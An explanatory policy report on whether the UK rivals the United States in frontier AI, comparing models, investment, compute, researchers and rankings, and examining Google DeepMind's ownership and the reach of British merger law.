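# The UK's position in frontier AI relative to the United States

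## What would make the UK a rival to the United States in frontier AI?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and British governments have often ranked the United Kingdom third. Google DeepMind, a leading laboratory owned by the American company Alphabet, has its headquarters in London. The British state runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 to test frontier models. People who call the UK a rival to the United States may mean DeepMind, AISI, or a future British company at the frontier, and the evidence for each is different.

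### What it takes to build a frontier model

General-purpose models can write, program, reason and operate other software, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job. Developers train these models by running a very large neural network on enormous quantities of text and other data while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its predictions are good. Running the finished model for users is called inference. The chips used for training and inference, and the power to run them, are called compute.

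There is no clear boundary between frontier models and the rest, because the best models keep improving. In 2025, California's legislature set a legal threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations of training. A chip performing a quadrillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand of them in perfect coordination would take just under four months. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) uses California's threshold to decide which countries have a frontier developer.

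The line is convenient, but it ages. A developer can cross it and still trail the leaders, so a claim to be at the frontier also needs test results. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a simulated break-in to a corporate network with 32 steps, as Woodward and Rogoyski report in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the leading American models to 28.5. (The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the figures compare maximum ability and not the products as sold.)

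Compute has grown faster than any other ingredient of frontier AI. According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), training a frontier model in 2024 took 10,000 times more computing power than in 2019, or more than sixfold growth every year. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading model multiplies by between two and three and a half each year, which over five years means an increase of between 32 and more than 500 times. Most developers have taken on more debt relative to their income than most other industries would tolerate. They also need more electricity than grids can easily supply, and Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) note in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that some British data-centre projects face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection under the present backlog.

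The UK starts from a strong position in AI talent. About 46,000 students graduated from AI-relevant courses at British universities in 2022, the most in Europe. But frontier work draws on a much smaller group, and the government set a separate goal of raising the UK's share of the world's top 1,000 AI researchers.

As of December 2026, the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American-owned. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra above Google's newly released Gemini 4 Neon. Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A Google memo leaked in 2023 argued that no laboratory had a "moat" to keep competitors from overtaking it. That is some encouragement to a latecomer, though it would still face the full cost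 of the chips.

### Ownership, location and influence

In the strongest sense, calling the UK a "rival" means that it owns a competitor to the American developers. Confirming this claim requires naming a company under British control that has trained its own model above the 10^26 line and scored close to the leaders in independent tests. If nobody can name one, the claim is false, even if the UK has many good AI companies in other lines of business. Control matters more than location because a foreign parent decides what its subsidiary builds and must itself obey a foreign government.

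The case for such a company rests partly on an analogy with social media. *24 months*, an essay from UK Sovereign AI, the state's AI investment programme, points out that ministers who want to regulate social media must bargain with firms "whose incentives, headquarters and lawmakers are an ocean away". On this argument, Britain needs AI companies that answer to it. The analogy is fair on jurisdiction but weaker on conduct, since a British company could also resist a British regulator.

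A looser claim is that frontier research happens in Britain, whoever owns the results. In 2025 the UK government pointed to DeepMind's headquarters and the London offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, but a list of offices doesn't prove the claim. Better evidence would show how much British teams contributed to a particular frontier model and whether any of its training ran on machines in the UK. The claim would fail if the London staff mostly sold or adapted models built by colleagues in California, or if the owners moved the core teams out of the country.

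Hosting AI labs brings the UK wages, tax revenue and know-how, and some of that know-how ends up in new companies. For example, in April 2026 the government invested in Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder, David Silver, was one of the chief architects of DeepMind. But hosting a lab does not give the UK the power to decide who may use its models.

The third possibility is that the British government influences how others build and use frontier AI, which would not require a British owner or laboratory. The case for British influence would be stronger if developers altered or delayed a model because British testers had found a fault, if other states copied British standards, or if Britain kept its access to American models despite an objection from Washington. There is already some evidence of this influence. Cavanaugh and Singer report that AISI was the only body outside the United States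 to which Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models in 2026.

But Anthropic gave that access by choice. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the UK, and found that none of them outside the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models. They also found that almost no public evaluation body has the power to act on its findings. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a London think tank, reports in *Locked in* that the US government has asked laboratories to withhold new models from AISI. If developers routinely comply with such requests, the UK will keep its influence only as long as the US government allows it. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes UK ministers who present the country as a leader on AI regulation but struggle to agree how far the rules should go.

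Whether the UK counts as a rival depends on whether the measure is ownership, location or influence, because a country can be strong in one and weak in another. London could host excellent research for decades without the UK owning any of it, and a respected testing body could thrive in a country with no laboratory.

### How British governments have described the country's place

Officials have moved between the three, usually without saying so. One early source for "third in the world" is the Global AI Index, which the news company Tortoise Media published in December 2020. Raconteur's *Will the new national strategy make the UK an AI superpower?* reports that the index put the UK behind the United States and China and slightly ahead of Canada and South Korea. The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, went further, calling the UK "a global superpower in AI"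 and setting out a ten-year plan for it to remain one.

The 2021 strategy cited as evidence the number of start-ups, the volume of conference papers and the level of private investment, in which the UK had ranked third in 2020. These are reasonable measures of research and business activity, but a country can do well on them without having trained a leading model. Few people in government would have thought to look for such a model in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The strategy also identified people, data, compute and finance as the sources of advantage in AI. That list holds up well, although it omits electricity.

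In January 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, introduced the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which he had commissioned from Matt Clifford. Kyle called Britain "the third largest AI market in the world" but warned that it risked falling behind the United States and China. A country can have a large AI market without a large research base if it buys what others make. Clifford wanted the UK to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker" and argued that by 2030 national champions at the frontier might be a pillar of national security. Given the lead of the existing firms, he did not expect private investors alone to pay for a new challenger. He recommended a new state unit to maximise the UK's stake in frontier AI, an approach closer to that of the industrial ministries of Japan and Singapore in the 1960s.

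That states the ownership claim as a goal. But the word "stake" was broad enough that the unit could either back new British companies or partner with firms already at the frontier. Clifford also listed DeepMind among the "local AI winners" without dwelling on its American parent, which blurred the distinction between being British-owned and being based in Britain.

The government's stated aims were narrower in 2026. Its January progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), repeated the aim of a stake in frontier AI and gave the new Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million to invest in British companies. But the report's headline ambition, for Britain to become the "fastest adopting AI country in the G7", was about using the technology. Early in the year, Lord Leong wrote to Baroness Kidron on the government's behalf, ruling out "total self-reliance" and saying that the UK needed access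 to the most capable models, which meant working with the leading companies.

Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, turned this into a doctrine in April at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. In her speech, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), she defined AI sovereignty as fewer over-dependencies and more resilience in areas of national priority. She said Britain should be a "keystone" of the world's technology, a partner that others cannot do without. She kept the phrase about makers and takers, and she refused to accept that the race in AI chips was lost. In *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, she summed up the approach as "building the best as well as using the best". This is mainly a claim to influence, which Britain would gain by owning some valuable parts of the technology that others need.

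Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. In *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), the think tank Chatham House advised the incoming government to aim for "the best of the rest, behind the US and China". In October, Narayan emphasised AISI's work on technical standards and Britain's 2027 G20 presidency in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Later that month he said that Britain could not afford to "rely entirely on technology built overseas", which leaves room for substantial reliance on foreign technology.

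He was speaking in support of a spending package that HM Treasury set out in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It added £60 million to the state's fund for British AI companies and £120 million to AISI. It also included a £100 million laboratory for biological threats, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models, so even a project to strengthen British security will rely partly on American AI. *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) reports a warning to Narayan that the country will end up buying the technology instead of developing it unless ministers invest urgently in domestic firms.

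In April 2026, Digital Catapult's *The UK at the AI frontier* still called the UK the third-largest AI market, but acknowledged on the same page that the United States and China dominate the development of frontier models.

### Sovereignty and the middle powers

AI sovereignty is the degree to which a country controls the AI it relies on. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) found governments racing to achieve it without a clear definition. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for the UK government's definition, Narayan (2026), then a junior minister, replied in April with a list of programmes, from supercomputers to the AI Security Institute, but did not define the term. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), published the previous autumn by the Cambridge group ai@cam, defined it as keeping the ability to make strategic choices about how AI develops and how people use it at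 home, and concluded that the UK was "not yet" sovereign in this sense.

It helps to judge sovereignty separately for chips, data centres, models and testing, since a country can be strong in one and weak in another. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* concludes that almost no country can control every layer, from minerals and energy up to applications. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a distinction that is more useful for a country of Britain's size. They think a state can realistically control inference, deployment, data and governance, but cannot realistically train frontier models at the leaders' pace. On that view, the UK should first give up its claim to own frontier models.

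The risk of depending on American models became clear in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could supply its two most advanced models to any foreign person, and the company withdrew them worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski accordingly divide countries into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", which are all the others, dependent to varying degrees.

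The better-off dependents are more commonly called "middle powers". Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition, and have variously based it on military strength, regional weight, conduct in international bodies and how a state describes itself. In AI policy, the term has a narrower meaning, an advanced economy outside the United States and China that controls no frontier developer. Kendall accepted the label in her April speech when she urged closer work with "other so-called middle power nations". Schwab and colleagues drop the wealth requirement to include countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, and test for a frontier developer by asking whether any developer headquartered in the jurisdiction had trained a model above the 10^26 line by 30 July 2026. France and Canada come closest to that line because Mistral AI and Cohere train their own general-purpose models,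 but published estimates put both companies below it.

The UK is among their twenty jurisdictions, and so counts as a state without a frontier developer, far short of a "global superpower in AI". But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a strict reading of the headquarters test could move the UK into the group of states with a frontier developer. The classification makes sense only if DeepMind counts as part of its American parent, which is the reason for defining a middle power by what it controls rather than what it hosts.

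## How large is the gap between the UK and the United States?

The United States has five to eight times as many researchers and leading papers as the UK, and about fifty times as much private investment and as many notable AI models. The investment figures are the better guide to whether the UK could build a frontier model. The model count is less reliable because it depends on whether DeepMind's work is counted as British or American.

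Most of the cross-country figures come from Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on the research group Epoch AI for data on models and on the companies Quid and Zeki for data on investment and researchers. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reproduces *The Economist*'s count of first authors on papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The table includes China and South Korea for scale. A dash means the source gives no figure for that country.

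| Measure | United States | China | South Korea | UK | US lead over UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 5 | 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | $1.8bn | $5.9bn | 48 to 1 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 59 | 172 | 11 to 1 |
| Data centres, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | – | 523 | 10 to 1 |
| First authors at NeurIPS, 2025 | 1,810 | 2,152 | 244 | 230 | 8 to 1 |
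| Leading AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | – | 5,960 | 34,370 | 6 to 1 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 | – | 9 | 5 to 1 |
| Public AI contracts, 2013–24 | $3.9bn | – | – | $1.6bn | 2.5 to 1 |

### Choosing the measures

These rows don't matter equally. In May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, with a method for deciding which ones matter. Analysts name the outcome they care about before collecting any data, then pick indicators, analyse the figures and work out what policy could change. Under this method, a country is competitive if it does at least as well as others towards the chosen outcome.

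GAO separates developing AI from deploying it in the real economy, because a country can do well at one without the other. It also divides indicators into drivers, which cause or enable an outcome, and signals, which measure progress towards it. For example, money for chips is a driver of frontier development, and a finished model is a signal.

GAO wrote its method for people assessing the United States, but it works for any country. For the ownership claim, the outcome is a frontier model under British control, and the signals are the models that British-owned companies release and how those models score on tests. The main drivers are capital, compute and a fairly small number of expert researchers. The assessment leaves out patents, national strategies and the share of firms using chatbots.

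The right measures depend on the outcome being compared. GAO's worked example ranks countries by their ability to influence global AI standards, and for that purpose a respected testing body might matter more than a large stock of chips. The fifty-to-one ratios therefore don't show that Britain lacks influence.

GAO also wants analysts to ask whether a country can sustain and improve its position. The trend in each figure therefore matters, and the trend in investment is bad for the UK.

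### Counting models

The UK has one entry in Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2025 and shares fourth place with Canada, France and Hong Kong. Epoch AI selects the models by hand. A model qualifies if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or attracts many citations, so the list is incomplete and is not limited to frontier models. The 2025 entries include nineteen from OpenAI, but also three from the University of Illinois and one from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit.

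Those totals come from a snapshot of the database taken on 12 February 2026, and Epoch keeps adding models. The web version of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models for the same year. The revision barely changes the ratio between the US and China, but the UK's count is only one, so a single extra British model would halve the ratio of American to British models.

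The rule for assigning models to countries matters more than the revisions. Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author affiliated with an institution there, so one model can count once for each of several countries. Read literally, this rule should credit the UK with any Google model whose paper has at least one author at DeepMind's London headquarters.

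Google produced twelve of the notable models of 2025, but the UK's total is one. This is probably because the people who coded the data assigned Google's authors to an American institution, wherever they worked. In a separate tally by organisation, Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's research under Google.

Suppose instead that all twelve counted as British. The UK's total would rise to thirteen, or to twelve if its one existing model is already Google's. It would move from joint fourth to third, far ahead of South Korea's five and far behind China's thirty. What happens to the American lead depends on whether the United States keeps its credit for the same models:

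- If both countries count them, as the rule on shared papers allows, the lead falls from 50 to 1 to just under 4 to 1.
- If the models move to the UK entirely, the American total drops to 38 and the lead to about 3 to 1.

Surely not all twelve of Google's models should count as British, since Google also has large research teams in California. But the UK would need only five of them to overtake South Korea and rank third.

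The recount is based on where people work, but Alphabet would still own all twelve models. As a count of frontier models under British control, the original figure of one is more accurate than thirteen. Even one may be too high, because a notable model need not be near the frontier.

The UK compares better on Epoch's broader list, which includes smaller and less prominent models. Stanford HAI reports that the list's cumulative total by 2025 was 1,618 models for the United States, 849 for China, 229 for the UK and 141 for France. That puts the UK third, with the United States ahead by about 7 to 1. British developers evidently build many models, but few recent ones have qualified as notable, at least under the current way of assigning models to countries.

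### Private investment

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $5.9 billion into British ones, a ratio of 48.5 to 1 according to Stanford HAI. A higher ratio of about 63 to 1 mismatches the years, comparing American investment in 2025 with the $4.5 billion invested in British companies in 2024. American companies attracted $109.1 billion in 2024, about 24 times as much as British ones, according to The CCPress' *U.S. AI investment hits $109.1B in 2024 amid policy shifts*.

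The correct ratio is lower than 63 to 1, but it doubled in a year because American investment grew by 160% while British investment grew by roughly 30%. From 2013 to 2025 as a whole, the ratio was 22 to 1. More than a third of all American investment since 2013 was made in 2025.

A few very large deals account for part of the gap. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round, nearly seven times what all British AI companies raised in the year. Without that round, American companies still raised about 42 times as much as British ones. California received $218 billion, but other states also contribute to the gap. Florida, which few people consider a centre of AI, attracted about $6 billion, roughly as much as the UK.

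Britain does better on the number of companies. It had 172 newly funded AI companies in 2025, slightly more than China and second only to the United States, which had about 11 times as many. But British companies receive much less investment. Dividing total investment by the number of newly funded companies gives about $146 million in the United States and $34 million in the UK. This average is crude because older companies raise money too, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than four to one.

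Quid's data cover events such as venture capital and private equity rounds, so they omit money that a parent company spends on its own subsidiary. Alphabet could double DeepMind's budget in London without changing the British figure. The data also omit state funding, which matters most for China. Its $12.4 billion figure is a poor measure of its investment in AI, because government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies there between 2000 and 2023.

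### Adjusting for the size of the economy

Some of the gap simply reflects the fact that the United States is a much bigger country. American GDP is roughly $30 trillion a year and British GDP roughly $4 trillion, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. Dividing each country's private AI investment in 2025 by its GDP gives:

- United States: $285.9 billion ÷ $30 trillion = about 0.95%
- UK: $5.9 billion ÷ $4 trillion = about 0.15%

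Adjusted for GDP, the American lead shrinks from 48.5 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. (The mistaken ratio of 63 to 1 would shrink to about 8.5 to 1.) The exact ratio varies slightly with exchange rates, but no reasonable estimate of GDP would close the gap.

On the same basis, South Korea comes to about 0.1% and China to about 0.06%, excluding Chinese state funding. The gap therefore reflects unusual strength in the United States rather than unusual weakness in the UK. McKinsey's *Sustaining America's competitive edge* puts the US share of world GDP at 26%. In 2025 the country received 83% of the world's private AI investment, more than three times its share of GDP. The UK, with about 3.5% of world GDP, received 1.7% of the investment, about half its share of GDP.

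Adjusting for the size of each economy is useful for judging how much of its resources a country commits to AI. It shouldn't be used to judge which countries can reach the frontier, because training a model doesn't cost less in a smaller economy.

Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, more than all the private investment in British AI that year, and OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion. If private AI investment in the UK were the same share of GDP as in the United States, it would come to about $38 billion a year. That could pay for a serious attempt at the frontier, but only if investors chose to put most of it into one or two companies.

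### Public spending

Stanford HAI finds that the US government committed about $20.4 billion to AI between 2013 and 2024, against $1.6 billion in the UK, an apparent lead of about 13 to 1. Government funding seems like an area where a smaller state could compensate for its size, but these figures alone don't show that Britain has failed to do so.

The American total includes $15.9 billion in grants, mostly for health and science research, while the British total covers only contracts because Stanford HAI had no systematic data on European grants. Contracts come to $3.9 billion in the United States and $1.6 billion in the UK, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. Relative to GDP, the UK has awarded about three times as much in contracts as the United States.

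Even this comparison overstates the UK's position, because British records often give the maximum value of a contract, which the government may never spend, whereas the American figures are sums that agencies have legally committed. Stanford HAI presents the two separately for this reason. The data do indicate that the UK leads Europe, having awarded more than three times as much as Germany and five times as much as France. The UK awarded 28% of its twelve-year total in 2024.

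For frontier AI, it matters more that all these sums are small. The US government's twelve-year total is about 7% of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. The US lead did not come from federal AI contracts and grants, and comparable spending would not give the UK a lead either. Governments can also help in ways these figures don't include, such as guaranteeing loans or speeding up power connections.

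### Compute and data centres

Compute is the driver closest to frontier training, but the national data on it are among the weakest. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's widely used AI chips, and that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But it breaks down the total by chip designer, not by the country that holds the chips.

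Stanford HAI reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the UK and 449 in China. It warns that these figures ignore size, computing capacity and use, so a modest hall of ordinary web servers counts the same as a campus built for training frontier models. The figures are therefore a poor measure of AI capacity, on which it is not credible that the UK is ahead of China.

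According to Noetic AI, in November 2025 the UK had 2% of the computing capacity on the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest computers. The list leaves out most of the private clusters on which companies train frontier models, so the UK's share of AI compute could be higher or lower. By 2025, Europe and Central Asia had 44 state-backed AI supercomputers and North America had 41, but these counts exclude privately owned systems, which provide most of the world's large-scale AI compute.

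A sound comparison would separately count the AI chips located in each country and the chips owned by each country's companies. The distinction matters for Britain because an American firm can build a data centre there and control who uses it. It matters less for the United States, where the largest owners are American.

Both countries depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, although its expansion in the United States began production in 2025. But American companies design most of those chips, which gives the United States some control over the supply chain that the UK lacks.

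### Researchers and papers

The UK comes closest to the United States in AI talent. Zeki, which identifies leading AI authors and inventors by output such as papers, datasets and models, found 34,370 in the UK and 220,520 in the United States in 2025. The United States has more than six times as many in total, but 1.3 times as many relative to population (64.8 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 49.6 in the UK).

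The per-capita gap nearly disappears among people with doctorates. About 51% of the British group have doctorates, the highest share of any country in the data, compared with 42% of the American group. Multiplying these shares by the rates above gives about 25 people with doctorates per 100,000 inhabitants in the UK and 27 in the United States. Switzerland, Singapore and Germany all have more leading authors and inventors per capita than the UK, with about 110 per 100,000 people in Switzerland and Singapore.

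Talent flows have also shifted slightly in Britain's favour. The United States still gains more AI researchers than it loses, but its net gain fell from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, according to Zeki's twelve-month averages. Britain's net gain was about 5, the next highest among the countries in the data. These numbers are small enough that a few hires by one laboratory could change them.

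The UK is further behind in research papers. It contributed to nine of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, compared with 46 for the United States, 41 for China and 14 for Australia. At NeurIPS in 2025, 230 first authors worked in the UK, slightly fewer than in South Korea and about an eighth of the American number. The UK fell from second place at the conference in 2016 to fourth in 2025, as China moved into first.

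*The Economist* assigns each paper to the country where its first author works, according to MUFG. A paper led by a first author at DeepMind in London therefore counts as British, while a model that the same researcher helps build counts as American in Stanford HAI's table. This is one reason Britain can look strong in research but almost absent from model-building.

Counts of authors and papers don't measure frontier skill very well. Zeki's total includes people who work on medical imaging, and leading developers keep much of their best work secret. A few hundred engineers with experience of very large training runs may matter more than tens of thousands of authors, but none of these sources gives a figure for them. Even so, Britain's gap with the United States is several times larger in capital than in trained people, which suggests that a shortage of trained people is not its main constraint.

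### Why the UK's rank varies

Composite rankings combine dozens of measures like these into one score, typically by converting each measure to a common scale, weighting it and adding up the results. The compilers' choices at each step can move a country several places even if nothing has changed in its laboratories.

The Global AI Index was the early source for calling the UK third. It uses 122 indicators, as Voronoi reports, and groups them under implementation, innovation and investment. Chatham House notes that the 2024 edition covered 83 countries and placed the UK fourth. Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy* gives the scores: 100 for the United States, 54 for China, 32 for Singapore, 30 for the UK and 28 for France.

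The UK trails the United States by seventy points. Only four points separate third place from fifth, so whether the UK ranks third, fourth or fifth matters little. Its position rests on fairly good scores in most categories, though it came 16th for development, which covers patents and open-source activity, and 17th for infrastructure.

A score of 30 against 100 still makes the gap look much smaller than the investment figures do, because the index also covers areas where countries differ less or where the United States does not lead. Italy ranked first for operating environment, which includes legislation and public trust, and Saudi Arabia ranked first for government strategy.

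A hypothetical country with 2% of the leader's investment and 2% of its models, but the same marks for strategy and public trust, would score (2 + 2 + 100 + 100) ÷ 4, or 51 out of 100, if the four measures had equal weight. That score would make it look about half as strong as the leader, even though it could barely compete at the frontier.

Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares the AI ecosystems of 36 countries, and Stanford HAI plans to update it by the end of 2026. Its data include model releases, publications and patents, so the rule that leaves Google's models out of the British total also applies to it. Changing that rule could raise the UK's score even if no researchers moved.

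An index that stresses deployment can rank countries very differently. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece in the telecoms trade press, gives most attention to AI at work in factories, ports, hospitals and power systems. It puts China first, South Korea second and Sweden third. The United States is tenth, and the UK is not in the top ten. The ranking may be useful for understanding industrial policy, but it is not a ranking of frontier capability, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in the United States.

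The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, catalogues government-backed projects that aim to reduce dependence on foreign AI in its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by one of the index's creators, the first edition had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions and sorted them into compute, models and data. By the second edition, in August, CNAS (2026) had found such projects in 67 countries and the European Union, up from 16 governments in 2023.

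The CNAS index leaves out the United States and China, so it can't measure the gap between the UK and either country. A high count may also mean either that a government is building real capacity or that it has started many small projects because it noticed how dependent it is.

A ranking of frontier AI that met GAO's standard would use far fewer indicators than any of these. It would record how each country's models score in independent tests, who owns the developers, how many AI chips those developers control and how much capital they can raise. It would also report raw amounts next to any figures adjusted for population or GDP. Adjusted figures show effort relative to a country's size, but who can pay for the next training run depends on the raw amounts.

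## Does Google DeepMind make the UK a frontier AI power?

Google DeepMind makes London one of the few places where people develop frontier models. But the British government has very little control over these models, because Google owns the laboratory, keeps most of its computers in other countries and decides what to release. Ministers could intervene in some future deals involving DeepMind, but they cannot reverse its sale to Google.

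### From start-up to Google division

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind said it sold partly to get access to compute, and its founders asked Google to keep the technology out of military use.

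Few British politicians paid attention when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The government made no formal statement, according to a 2024 essay by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies. DeepMind came up in Parliament once in 2014, in a Lords debate on research spending months after the sale. In 2018 Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired the government taskforce that became AISI, asked whether ministers should have blocked the deal and whether they could still buy DeepMind back. AI Now thinks DeepMind may never have been independent in the sense Hogarth meant, because American venture capital was involved from early on.

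DeepMind's founders tried to leave Google, in an effort known as Project Mario that Sebastian Mallaby describes in his biography of Hassabis. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards an independent DeepMind. Lawyers and bankers then spent three years pressing Google to let the company go. Google refused, and the talks ended in 2021.

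That failure may have kept DeepMind at the frontier. Google plans to spend up to $205 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), and Hoffman's pledge would cover about 0.5 per cent of that. An independent DeepMind would have had to raise tens of billions of dollars, probably from American investors, or tie itself to another cloud company, as OpenAI did with Microsoft. Blocking the sale in 2014 therefore seems more likely to have left Britain with a smaller research company today than with a frontier developer.

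In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI laboratory in California. The combined laboratory has researchers in the UK and the US and develops Gemini, Google's main family of general-purpose models. Since the merger, it has been hard to call Google's best model British, even by the looser test of where it was built.

### What is in London and what is elsewhere

The person who runs Gemini now works in California. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026 to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over the laboratory and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View earlier in the year. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important project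 on AI coding, also moved there from the UK.

Google denies that power has shifted. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan the opposite, and one called the change a "small step" in a gradual trend.

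Accounts also differ on why Hassabis stepped back. Semafor's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* fits Google's version, in which he wanted more time for science. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, presents both this version and a less favourable one that starts with a dispute over control in 2024. The result is the same in both versions and matters more for Britain than his motives.

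A large part of Google DeepMind is still in London. In summer 2026 Google opened a new headquarters, Platform 37, in King's Cross at a cost of about $1 billion. There seems to be no public figure for how many of Gemini's developers work there, so nobody outside Google can say how much of the model was developed in the UK.

Most of Google's compute is outside the UK. In 2025 Google promised to invest £5 billion in the UK over two years, or $6.7 billion according to *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025). That total is about 3% of Google's capital budget for 2026 alone, and it covers more than AI chips.

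The parent company also decides who may use Gemini. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider. This is the clearest evidence of who controls Gemini, since neither the conditions the founders set in 2014 nor the objections of staff in London stopped the deal.

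DeepMind is a frontier developer. On 28 October, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index, though only selected users had access to it. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranked third. As a coding agent, Neon roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at about half the cost per task, although coding had been Google's main weakness in the summer. These results superseded the ranking Nolan reported in August, when Google's strongest released model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

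Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before the August reshuffle, and Kavukcuoglu had been taking over Gemini for some time before that, so the move to California is a poor explanation for the recovery.

### What British law can reach

Ministers had little power over the sale in 2014. The Enterprise Act 2002 let them intervene in mergers on national-security grounds, but in most cases only if the target had UK turnover above £70 million or the merger created or increased a 25% share of a UK market. DeepMind had no products on sale. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 replaced those rules for national security and has no minimum turnover. It works in four steps:

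1. Someone gains control of a company or an asset. For companies, this includes taking a stake past 25%, 50% or 75%, or gaining material influence over policy. Assets include source code, algorithms and trade secrets.
2. In 17 sensitive sectors, including some uses of AI, anyone buying a large enough stake in a company must notify the government first. If the buyer completes the deal without approval, it is void.
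3. A minister can "call in" a deal for assessment, even if nobody had to notify the government, on reasonable suspicion of a risk to national security.
4. After the assessment, the minister can clear the deal, attach conditions, block it or order the parties to undo it.

The Act covers only acquisitions made since 12 November 2020. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, took over Newport Wafer Fab in Wales in July 2021, six months before the Act came into force. In November 2022 ministers used the Act to order Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the business. They cannot use it to make Google sell DeepMind, which Google bought in January 2014.

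Changes at DeepMind since 2020 don't give ministers much scope to use the Act either. It can apply to reorganisations within a corporate group, so a minister might have argued that the 2023 merger with Google Brain gave some Google company new control over British assets. But ministers normally have only six months to call in a deal after learning of it, and Google announced the merger publicly. The 2026 reshuffle changed reporting lines, which is not an acquisition.

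The Act would matter more if Alphabet tried to sell DeepMind. Ministers could block a sale to a buyer they distrusted, or perhaps require the new owner to keep certain research in Britain. They could also review a transfer of software from DeepMind's British company to an American affiliate. The Act covers know-how, and in 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. But the recipient must gain some new ability to use or direct the asset. Google probably already has the right to use whatever DeepMind makes, so the Act may not cover such a transfer.

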